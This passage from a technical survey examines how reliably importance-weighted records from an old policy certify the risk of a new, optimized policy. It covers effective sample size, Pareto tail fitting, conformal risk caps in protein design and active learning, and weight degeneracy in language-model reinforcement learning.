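The average share must be small whenever reweighting is accurate, although the proven bound is too weak for practical use. The converse has been proved only for certain large systems involving exponential tilts, the family of distributions that an optimizer with a KL penalty produces. The proof also requires that the quantity corresponding to average reward not jump as the penalty changes.

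They also give a counterexample in which the old policy chooses equally among a million actions, and the new policy takes one of them half the time and spreads the rest evenly. A record of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of not containing the favored action. Every observed weight is then 0.5, and each makes up 0.001 of the total. Even including the rare records that contain the favored action, the largest share averages only 0.002. The agent would pass the test although half of its new behavior is missing from the record. In this case, the average weight of 0.5 would reveal the problem.

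### What the effective sample size leaves out

The effective sample size is supposed to compare reweighting with direct sampling from the new policy. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the derivation of the usual formula from that definition and find several approximations. It ignores the bias from dividing by the sum of the weights and drops a remainder term that nobody has shown to be small. The formula always gives a value between 1 and n, even though the true value can be close to zero and is exactly zero when the estimate has infinite variance.

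Elvira and colleagues simulated a normal distribution whose mean shifted by up to three standard deviations, using samples of 4, 16 and 256. The formula's estimate was always too high, and the error grew with the shift. At three standard deviations, K² is about 8,100, so by that measure 256 records are worth about 0.03 direct draws, but the formula can't return less than 1.

The formula sometimes underestimated the effective sample size when the simulations changed the spread instead of the mean. The true value could even exceed n, because a wider distribution produced more of the extreme values that mattered most for the estimate. A low value from the formula therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is bad. Similarly, records from an old policy that fails more often than the new one can contain more information about failures than the new policy's own records.

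The formula also ignores how rare the loss is. If the two policies are identical, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000, even if a harm occurs only once in 10,000 actions and there is a 90% chance that the records contain no case of it. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the loss before applying the formula. In the three-action world, this reduces the effective sample size from 177 to 27. The corresponding relative error is about 19%, which matches the standard error calculated earlier. A cautious user would most need this version when the record contains no failures, but it is undefined in that case.

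Pournaderi also measured how much reliability can differ between shifts with the same K². All three shifts had a K² of 16/7, so the effective sample size of 2,000 records was 875 for each. The table gives the variance of the miss rate, multiplied by n, for a method with a 90% coverage target.

| Where the new policy puts more weight | Predicted variance | Variance over 20,000 simulated calibration sets |
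|---|---|---|
| Inputs with large prediction errors | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Inputs unrelated to the errors | 0.206 | 0.205 |
| Inputs with small prediction errors | 0.114 | 0.114 |

The variance differs by a factor of more than two. The usual calculation from the effective sample size gives 0.206 for all three shifts, so it is too optimistic for the first, which most resembles optimization against a flawed score.

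### Fitting the tail of the weights

An agent can also use the largest weights it has seen to estimate how much larger the unseen ones might be. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) does this with the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. For positive k, the probability that a weight exceeds t falls like t^(−1/k), so k = 1/p, where p is the tail exponent used earlier. If k is 0.5 or more, K² is infinite.

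1. Take the largest weights. Their number is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, which is 94 for 1,000 records.
2. Fit the distribution to them and read off the estimate k̂.
3. Replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, none of them above the largest observed weight.
4. Give a warning if k̂ exceeds 0.7 or 1 − 1/log₁₀ n, whichever is smaller.

The limit on k̂ is 0.5 for 100 records, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. It comes from a rule of thumb that a usable estimate requires at least 10^(1/(1−k)) records, which is ten billion for k = 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many records, instead of the usual four. Above 0.7, bias from smoothing dominates the error, and the estimated standard error becomes unreliable.

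For the optimizer with a KL penalty λ and exponentially distributed rewards, k is 1/λ. At λ = 1.1, the rule gives a required sample size of about 10¹¹ records, while exp(KL) gives a misleadingly low 2,000.

Vehtari and colleagues tested the method on distributions with up to 1,024 dimensions, using 10,000 draws. The ratio was bounded in every case, so K² was always finite. But by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any appreciable weight, and k̂ rose past 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew. At 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any ratio in the sample. The weights behaved as if they were unbounded at realistic sample sizes, and the high k̂ correctly reflected this.

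They also used the method to check statistical models of 105 proteins in 283 breast tumor samples. Reweighting let them estimate how well each model would predict a tumor sample if it had been fitted without that sample. The estimated errors were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 and too small when it was above. They refitted the models only for the 405 cases above 0.7, which took 42 hours, while refitting for every case would have taken 125 days. An agent could use k̂ in the same way to decide when it needs new data.

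Vehtari and colleagues concede that a tail can look light in the sample when it is actually heavy, citing Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample. They call such cases artificial and report that they have never met one in practice, except with very small samples. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary statistical work, but less so for an optimizing agent. Optimizing against a score with a single large error could plausibly produce a new policy that puts half its probability on one action that the old policy almost never took.

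### Sampling from the new policy

The warning signs so far come from searching the old policy's data for the new policy's behavior. An agent can often detect degeneration better by drawing proposals from the new policy, without carrying them out, and computing their ratios. Heavy weights then appear as often as they would under the new policy. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, about half the proposals would be the missing action. In the one-in-a-million example, 300 proposals would have a 95% chance of including the rare action. In the 100-choice example, 100 simulated episodes would estimate the KL divergence with a standard error of 0.4 nats. K² would still be hard to estimate, because most of it comes from about one in a thousand of the new policy's episodes.

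Such proposals can also contribute to a guarantee. If the largest ratio among m independent proposals is c, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/m of the new policy's actions have a ratio above c. The agent can count all of those actions as failures, which adds 3/m to its bound on the risk (0.001 for 3,000 proposals), and use a certificate with β = c for the rest. The 5% chance of error adds to the certificate's own δ. The proposals must use contexts drawn independently from the distribution the agent will face, which is difficult when later contexts depend on how the world responds to earlier actions.

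Without this allowance, the largest observed ratio is not a proven bound, unlike a cap that the agent imposes on its policy. Among the 1,000 recorded episodes from the 100-choice example, the largest weight is 54, but an episode with 100 bold choices would have a weight of 4 × 10¹⁴.

An average weight well below 1, a single record with a large share of the total weight, or a k̂ above its limit is a good reason to reject a step or collect more data. A low effective sample size is weaker evidence, because the old policy may have produced more of the relevant failures. Even if all of these measures look good, they don't justify taking the step, because the logged data can't rule out a heavy weight on an action they don't contain. To justify the step, the agent needs a certificate that uses a proven bound on the ratio, or a test of the new policy itself.

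## Experiments with optimizers held to a risk limit

Algorithms for agents that keep learning use approximate weights, so theorems alone can't show whether a risk limit holds over many rounds of optimization. Researchers have tested this with proteins, standard regression datasets and artificial design problems. The earliest experiments let the optimizer move freely and measured how well prediction intervals kept their coverage. In more recent ones, the risk tolerance determines how far the optimizer may move.

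### One round of protein design

To score an optimizer, an experimenter has to know the true result of anything it might propose. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions, for which another group had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations. The starting policy picked combinations uniformly at random. The researchers fitted a linear model to 96, 192 or 384 noisy measurements, then drew a new sequence with probability proportional to e^(ηr), where r is the predicted brightness. A KL penalty produces the same exponential tilt, and a larger η means stronger optimization.

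The experiment used 2,000 trials at each setting, with intervals intended to contain the true brightness 90% of the time. Coverage stayed close to that target and never exceeded 92.4%, but the intervals widened as η rose from 0 to 6. Many intervals spanned the dataset's full range of brightness, and were therefore uninformative, at η = 4 with 96 records and at η = 6 with 96 or 192 records.

The effect of stronger optimization also depended on whether the model predicted blue or red brightness. For blue light, a larger η kept raising the chance that a proposal's whole interval lay above the true brightness of one of the parent proteins. For red light, that chance fell once η passed 2. The predicted brightness kept rising, so a user who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to stop at 2.

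The virus-protein experiment described earlier had far more data. Fannjiang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 7.5 million sequences from a standard random library, then calibrated with 10,000 others in each of 500 trials. They obtained designs with known results by rejection sampling from 990,000 held-out sequences. The number of accepted sequences fell from several thousand at η = 1 to single digits at η = 7.

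These counts roughly measure how far the policy had moved. Standard rejection sampling keeps 1/β of the draws, so β rose from a few hundred to more than 100,000. With 10,000 calibration records and a 90% target, prediction sets become infinite for ratios above about 1,100. This fits the results reported earlier, where almost no sets were infinite up to η = 4 but more than 17% were at η = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest an η of 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise for this task.

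Ordinary weights, which do not account for the data's influence on the policy, tended to make the intervals wider than necessary in the fluorescence experiments. The two methods gave more similar intervals with more data or weaker optimization, because a single record then had less influence on the policy.

### Many rounds of design and active learning

Over several rounds, incomplete corrections left coverage below the target. In 2024 experiments, Prinster and colleagues had the agent add each result to its data and retrain before making its next choice. They used the same fluorescent proteins and four regression datasets, from which an active learner picked the records it was most uncertain about. The target coverage was again 90%.

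| Task | Starting records | η | Rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design, linear model | 32, for both training and calibration | 8 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Protein design, neural network | 32 for training, 32 for calibration | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| Active learning | 64 for training, 16 for calibration | 10 | 70 | 350 |

Computing exact weights would have required summing over a huge number of orderings, so Prinster and colleagues accounted only for the last few rounds of feedback. Accounting for two rounds was enough to keep coverage at the target for the linear model, and three were enough for the other two tasks. Coverage fell below the target with methods that ignored the shift or corrected for only one round of it. With the linear model, for example, the one-round correction missed the target in rounds 2, 3 and 4.

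Adaptive conformal inference, which becomes more conservative after each failure, also lost coverage in active learning. Larger corrections made coverage worse on the wing-noise data, possibly because the calibration set had changed by the time each correction took effect.

Computing time rises quickly as the weights account for more rounds of feedback. With 16 initial calibration records, computing the weights took about 1.6 milliseconds for three rounds and 14 seconds for six.

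The neural-network agent sometimes received infinite intervals. With 32 calibration records, this happens to any proposal whose weight is more than about 3.6 times the records' average. Collecting more data did not solve the problem, and larger starting sets tended to produce wider intervals when Prinster and colleagues varied them from 16 to 64 records each. They attribute this to better-trained models proposing more extreme sequences. The theorems describe how far an agent can move for a given amount of data, but here the extra data also made the agent move further.

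An appendix experiment limits the shift directly. The active learner normally chooses a record with probability proportional to e^(ηu), where u is the model's uncertainty about that record. The experiment caps this quantity at the largest value that keeps the new record's share of the total weight below 10%, so the one-round weights can never produce an infinite interval. With 16 calibration records, the cap is about 1.8 times their average weight. About half of the new records join the calibration set, so after 70 rounds it holds about 51 records and the cap is about 5.7 times the average.

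The cap removed every infinite interval on all four datasets, and coverage stayed at the target. The model's prediction error sometimes fell more slowly at first, but on most datasets it ended up about the same as without the cap. In these experiments, though, the intervals described the model's prediction errors, and no action could cause harm.

### Bayesian optimization with conformal sets

*Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* by Stanton, Maddox and Wilson is the 2023 attempt, mentioned earlier, to build conformal sets into an optimizer. According to Prinster and colleagues, it steers the search towards regions where the prediction sets have a bounded width at the user's declared miss rate.

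This method uses the calibration when choosing actions, but it relies on estimated likelihood ratios, and errors in those estimates void the guarantee. Stanton and colleagues noted that the theory at the time did not cover repeated rounds. The guarantee also limits only how often the prediction sets miss the true outcome, so it cannot bound how often the agent does something harmful.

### Letting the tolerance set the cap

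Conformal policy control was designed to close these gaps, and Prinster and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In each, the method used the recorded violations to set a cap on the likelihood ratio.

| Task | Safe starting policy | Optimizer | Tolerance | Violation rate with the cap | Performance with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, three datasets | Favors typical records | Favors records the model is uncertain about | 0.2 | Within the tolerance | Error falls, sometimes below the uncapped agent's |
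| Bayesian optimization | Normal distribution, mostly over allowed points | Seeks the largest expected improvement | 0.4 | Well below the tolerance | Equal or better |
| Sequence design | Small language model | Preference training | Several values | Within the tolerance | Slightly better at tolerances above 0.6 |

Prinster and colleagues do not report the number of runs behind these averages, the caps the method chose, or the share of proposals it rejected. The violation rates therefore show that the limit held, but not how far the agents moved from their safe policies.

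The active learning experiments used datasets on robot-arm movements, wing noise and medical spending. None includes a safety constraint, so Prinster and colleagues invented one. They made a record more likely to be infeasible the more its features departed from the dominant pattern in the data. The model also tends to be most uncertain about such records, so an uncapped learner favors them. Each agent started with 48 records and made ten choices.

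Only about ten of the 48 records were for calibration, so the optimizer could not move far from the safe policy. By the formula for the largest admissible weight, ten records with no violations allow a weight of at most 2.5 at α = 0.2. If one of the ten is a violation and the weights are roughly equal, the limit is about 1.25, and with two violations even the safe policy fails the test. The experiment may therefore have tested the retreat to the safe policy more than large moves away from it.

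The published settings also cast doubt on whether the starting policy was safe. They make about half of all records infeasible, and the starting policy chooses no record more than 2.7 times as often as any other. At least 1/(1 + 2.7), or 27%, of its choices would then be infeasible, which exceeds the tolerance of 20%. The 2024 experiments used a stronger bias towards typical records, which can give a rate below 20%. Since the measured rates were within the tolerance, the listed bias may be a misprint. If it is correct, the agents did not start from a safe policy.

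In the Bayesian optimization experiment, the agent searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional test function, parts of which were off limits. The safe policy was a normal distribution centered away from the best point. The baseline was a 2024 method by Tian and colleagues that learns a classifier for the constraint. Prinster and colleagues ran it at three sampling temperatures, which control how strongly it favors the most promising points.

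The baseline's violation rate was well above 0.4 at all three temperatures, although the lower ones slightly reduced early violations. Three temperatures are too few to show that no safe one exists, but the baseline has no setting for risk tolerance, so its user would have to find a safe temperature by trial and error, causing real violations along the way. When conformal policy control capped the baseline's choices, the rate stayed well below 0.4 at each temperature, so the two methods can be used together.

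The sequence design task imitates protein engineering. The agent writes a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32 and scores points for including four hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighboring symbols make a sequence infeasible, like a protein that a cell cannot produce.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates its best sequences, first produced about 100,000 scored examples. Prinster and colleagues trained a language model with 14 million parameters on pairs in which a limited edit had raised the score, and used it as the safe policy. They then improved the model over 20 rounds of *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the better of two outputs. They chose this method as a hard test because earlier work found that it often produces infeasible sequences.

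Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With a cap, the user could set that share through α, and scores still improved from round to round. These results support the mixture approximation used in the working algorithm, which has not been proved for repeated rounds but worked over the 20 rounds tested here.

### Why a limit can improve performance

In all three tasks, some capped agents did better than uncapped ones. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the capped agents wasted fewer trials on infeasible actions. This is plausible for sequence design, where an infeasible sequence gets no useful score. If more than 80% of proposals are infeasible, fewer than 20 in every 100 trials can give a useful score. A tolerance of 0.7 raises that to at least 30 on average, an increase of more than 50%.

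However, none of the experiments isolates the effect of wasted trials. An experiment could do this by giving the uncapped agent extra trials until it had as many feasible results as the capped one. If the gap between them disappeared, wasted trials would explain it; otherwise, the cap might be helping in some other way, such as by keeping the model close to sequences it already handles well.

The explanation is weaker for active learning, because infeasible records there still returned labels, though noisier ones. The capped learner also chose more typical records, and the test set was a random sample of the same dataset, so training on typical records could reduce the test error even if choosing infeasible ones wasted nothing.

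In sequence design, the benefit appeared at tolerances above 0.6, which allow more than six in ten proposals to fail. A laboratory might accept that failure rate for syntheses, but it would be unacceptable for a medical device whose failures harm patients. The result shows that an optimizer can take so much risk that restricting it slightly improves its performance as well as its safety. It gives no reason to expect the same at a tolerance of 1%, where the cap would exclude far more of the proposals the optimizer would otherwise make.

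### Rare, severe and hidden harms

In all these experiments, violations were common, had minor consequences and were visible as soon as the agent acted. These conditions are ideal for checking calibration, because a few hundred actions can show whether a violation rate is near 20% or 40%. A tolerance of 0.001 would be much harder to test, since confirming it takes about 3,000 harm-free actions. The agent would also need at least 999 calibration records, with no violations, before even its safe policy passed the test. With 10,000 such records, the largest admissible weight would still be only about 10.

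The reported rates are also averages over runs, so they test the marginal guarantee and not the risk in any one run. With ten calibration records, the risk in one run could differ greatly from the average. If a safe policy fails 15% of the time, about one run in five will have no failures among its ten records. Those runs can take the largest steps, even though their starting policy is no safer than in the other runs.

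The largest policy in these experiments had 14 million parameters and generated 32 symbols at a time, so the experiments did not test the long outputs for which reweighting and rejection sampling are hardest.

Prinster and colleagues tested much stricter tolerances, from 0.5% to 10%, in a task with no optimizer. They split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions into individual claims, then used their related method for adjustable losses to remove claims in which the model had little confidence. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below each tolerance. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. They calibrated the method on about 3,400 questions, compared with ten records in the active-learning task.

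These labels also came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared each claim with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers only the errors this grader caught. If 5% of the claims it accepted were false, a measured error rate of 1% would correspond to a true rate of about 6%. More calibration data labeled the same way would not reveal the difference.

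## Measurements from reinforcement learning of language models

Weight degeneracy also occurs in reinforcement learning of language models with billions of parameters, far larger than the model in the sequence-design experiment. Developers often update a model on answers that a slightly older copy of it wrote, and they correct for the difference with likelihood ratios. Several groups have recorded how the effective sample size changes as the two copies diverge. A risk estimate would weight recorded losses by the same ratios, so these records also indicate how quickly a large model's old answers stop being evidence about its current behavior.

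### Why the data lag behind the model

In each round of training, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a checker scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Generation is slow, and a few long answers can hold up the rest. To save time, developers either make several updates on each large set of answers or run generation and training simultaneously on separate processors. Either way, the model has usually changed by the time it is trained on an answer. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes *policy lag*, the number of updates by which the copy generating answers is behind the copy being trained, from *policy drift*, the distance between the two copies' token probabilities.

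Some drift remains even without lag. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the programs for generation and training run the same model with different numerical precision and batching, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The system should therefore store the probability the generator used.

Write R for an answer's reward, b for a baseline such as the average reward, and w for the answer's likelihood ratio. The update follows the average of

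w × (R − b) × (gradient of the answer's log-probability).

If one answer carries most of the weight, it largely determines how the whole model changes.

### Ratios for tokens and for whole answers

Weighting by a whole answer's ratio, the product of its tokens' ratios, gives the correct update on average but suffers from the curse of horizon. Many methods instead weight each token by its own ratio, which is much more stable. This corrects for the choice of that token but ignores how likely the current model is to write the preceding text, so the update is biased even with unlimited data.

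Suppose the tokens' log ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The effective sample size for tokens is 99.9% of the number of tokens. For whole answers, it is 41% of the number of answers when each answer has 1,000 tokens, and 3% when each has 4,000. A high effective sample size for tokens therefore doesn't rule out a very low one for whole answers. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that n old samples are worth at most n/exp(KL) new ones, because K² is never below exp(KL).

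### Effective sample size as the generating copy ages

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 17,000 math problems, for 1,000 updates of 1,024 answers each. In each round of the conventional setup, the model wrote enough answers for several updates and then trained on them in turn. With 16 updates per round, the effective sample size fell during training, and with 32 it fell further. Learning with 32 updates per round eventually became slower and unstable, and with 64 it diverged.

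Their own system sends new weights to the generator after every update, even in the middle of an answer, so the first tokens of a long answer can be very old. Some were more than 50,000 answers behind, or about 49 updates, compared with at most 31 in the 32-update setup. But the maximum lag is a poor guide to drift. The effective sample size was still about as high as with eight updates per round, probably because later tokens came from much newer weights.

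In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probability ratios computed over whole answers to examine how training fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with answers up to ten updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the copy generating answers and the copy being trained rose sharply, and the reward and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell sharply. The same sequence occurred in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with answers up to 12 updates old.

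The collapse therefore came before the training failure, which makes it useful as a warning. This order doesn't prove that the collapse caused the failure, since rapid changes in the model could produce both. The smaller model also ran on processors with unusually large numerical differences between generation and training. Huang and colleagues chose these processors as a stress test, and training without lag went smoothly on them.

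*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar evidence for token ratios. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, when the average log-ratio was only −0.15 nats per token. By step 40, 11% of tokens had a ratio below 0.5, compared with 28% under a normal distribution with the same average. Most tokens hardly changed, and a few accounted for much of the drift.

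### Smaller steps when few answers count

Huang and colleagues' method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

learning rate = usual rate × √(effective share of this batch / effective share without lag).

The learning rate is scaled by the square root of the effective share, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of answers. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam optimizer that a batch four times as large allows twice the learning rate. If the effective share drops from 100% to 4%, the learning rate falls to a fifth.

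VCPO also chooses the baseline that minimizes the noise in the update:

b = Σ w²g²R / Σ w²g²,

where g is the size of each answer's gradient. Answers with large weights and large gradients would otherwise add the most noise, so they count most in the baseline. The table compares VCPO with training without lag.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Accuracy before training | Accuracy without lag | Accuracy with VCPO | GPU hours without lag | GPU hours with VCPO |
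|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 1.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition math | 10 | 40.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| Exam problems, with tools | 2 | 5.3% | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

In a further test, VCPO kept training stable with a lag of up to 128 updates. Other remedies did worse. On grade-school mathematics, capping extreme ratios only delayed the collapse, and one rule for discarding them removed nearly every answer. A KL penalty towards a reference model didn't prevent the collapse, perhaps because it limits the distance from that model rather than from the copy that wrote the answers. On competition mathematics, a learning rate ten times lower made training more stable but slower, and the model ended up less accurate. VCPO did better by lowering the learning rate only when the importance weights became uneven.

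VCPO applies every update. With a reference share of 100%, it still uses 4% of the usual learning rate even if one of 512 answers carries all the weight. A safety test would have to reject such an update or require new data.

### A cap set by each batch

The usual baseline in this field is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a fixed limit in the favored direction, typically 0.8 or 1.2, moving it further does not increase the objective.

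Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, replace the fixed range with a number computed from each batch. Let e be the effective sample size of the token ratios, divided by the number of tokens. Their method, P3O, minimizes the sum over tokens of

−min(w, e) × A × ln π₁ + (1 − e) × KL,

where w is now the token's ratio, A is the answer's reward relative to its group, π₁ is the current model's probability for the token, and the KL divergence is measured from the generating copy. The gradient calculation treats e and min(w, e) as constants. When the two copies agree, e is 1 and the update is the same as GRPO's. If e falls to 0.6, no token has a weight above 0.6, and a pull of strength 0.4 draws the model back towards the generating copy.

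P3O showed its clearest gain over GRPO when Fakoor and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and generated its answers at lower numerical precision. The lower precision meant that every token's probability differed slightly between generation and training, even though no token came from an older version of the model. Both methods reached a reward of about 0.55 at step 16. GRPO's reward then fell and was below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the GRPO model from step 30 got 0.2% of its attempts right and the P3O model 17.3%. The model had scored 7.7% before training.

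Each of these results comes from a single run, and P3O did not always perform best. In one comparison without old answers, GRPO with a range of 0.4 to 1.6 scored higher than P3O on all five benchmarks when long answers were allowed. With answers up to ten versions old, GRPO was ahead in the middle of training and P3O was ahead at the end.

Both methods collapsed when the generator sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely. The software recorded the probabilities before applying the temperature, so neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected the change. Fakoor and colleagues also warn that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the two policies are close.

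### Raising the weights to a power

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, prevent the effective sample size from collapsing by changing the weights themselves. They replace each whole-answer ratio w with wᵃ. For the G answers to each prompt, a is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which

(Σ wᵃ)² / Σ w²ᵃ ≥ κG,

where κ is the target share. At a = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at a = 0 they are all equal, so a solution always exists. The left-hand side never increases with a, so the algorithm can find the solution by repeatedly halving the interval.

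The experiments used eight answers per prompt and a κ of 0.85, which requires an effective sample size of at least 6.8. If seven answers have a ratio of 1 and the eighth has a ratio of 20, the effective sample size is 1.8. Raising each ratio to the power 0.31 reduces the largest to 2.5 and increases the effective sample size to 6.8.

The new weights are correct for a policy between the two copies, with probabilities proportional to π₁ᵃπ₀¹⁻ᵃ. A high effective sample size means that the batch represents this intermediate policy well, but it may represent the current model badly. This mismatch may be acceptable when updating the model, but it would be dangerous when estimating risk. If the eighth answer in the example were the only harmful one, the change would reduce its share of the weight from 74% to 26%, which would also lower the estimated risk.

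Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tested TETPO with answers up to 32 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Method | Treatment of the ratios | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Clips each token's ratio | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | Clips the geometric mean over the answer | 39.0% | 16.1% |
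| GEPO | Divides by an average over the group | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | Discards tokens with extreme ratios | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | Raises whole-answer ratios to a power | 44.4% | 18.5% |

The lead of about two points over the best alternative is several times the variation between runs. But the ratios were only approximate, because the generator excluded the least likely tokens when sampling and the recorded probabilities did not account for this. The current model could therefore write answers that the generator could not, so the coverage condition failed. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that answers sampled under this restriction cannot give an exact estimate for the unrestricted model.

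### Why clipping each token does not limit the total change

GRPO's clipping resembles the cap in conformal policy control, but it limits the overall change much less. Even if every token's probability ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, each token could add about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Over a 1,000-token answer, the divergence could reach about 20 nats, and reweighting would then need about exp(20), or 500 million, old answers.

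Clipping doesn't enforce the range on each token either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, give an example with two equally likely actions, one better than average and one worse. Once the worse action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, both ratios reach their limits and the clipped objective becomes flat. It is still flat at a probability of 0.001, where the KL divergence is 2.8 nats. The clipped objective stops rewarding further movement, but it doesn't pull the policy back if other updates move it further, and the divergence has no upper limit.

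Li and colleagues instead clip by the *prefix ratio* r, the product of the token ratios from the start of the answer up to the current token. They prove that

new performance − old performance = average over old answers of Σ rₜAₜ,

where Aₜ is the advantage of token t under the old policy. The prefix ratio corrects both for the chance of reaching that point in the text and for the choice of token. Later tokens don't need a correction, because the advantage already averages over how the old policy would continue. Since the identity is exact, the trust-region penalty for unfamiliar states is unnecessary. The training method departs from it, however, by taking the tth root of the ratio and using one reward score for the whole answer.

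To set its limits, EPIC uses the fact that the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, over the first t tokens, is the average of r − 1 − ln r. The limits are the two values of r, one below 1 and one above, that solve

r − 1 − ln r = tδ/p.

p is the geometric mean of the old probabilities of those t tokens, and δ is 0.0005 for the lower limit and 0.002 for the upper. Suppose p is 0.8 and every token in a good answer has become 1% more likely. Clipping each token's ratio at 1.2 would never take effect, but the prefix ratio would pass its upper limit at the 44th token.

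Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, making eight updates on each set of 512 answers. Over three runs, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for GRPO, 32.8% for GSPO and 35.5% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit. The researchers used the same benchmark scores to pick the best version of the model from each run, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates all these figures. CTPO, which also clips prefix ratios, reached only 34.0%, which suggests that how EPIC sets its limits also matters.

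In the median training step, the logarithm of the prefix ratio had an average absolute value of 0.7 nats, or a factor of two. Ratios of this size are manageable, but EPIC's clipping, like GRPO's, is not a hard limit.

### Distance from the starting model

The ratios in these experiments compare the current model with the copy that generated the latest answers. The training system keeps replacing that copy, so the effective sample size can stay high even as the model moves far from where it started. The main experiments in VCPO, P3O and TETPO used no KL penalty towards the starting model. Applying a safety record from before training to the current model would require ratios relative to the starting model, and after hundreds of updates these would probably be far more extreme than the ratios within any batch.

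The experiments are good evidence that a few heavy weights make updates unreliable in large models and that adapting the update to the weights helps. But they measured stability and reward on problems with checkable answers, not harm, and a model could train just as stably on a reward that favors harmful answers.
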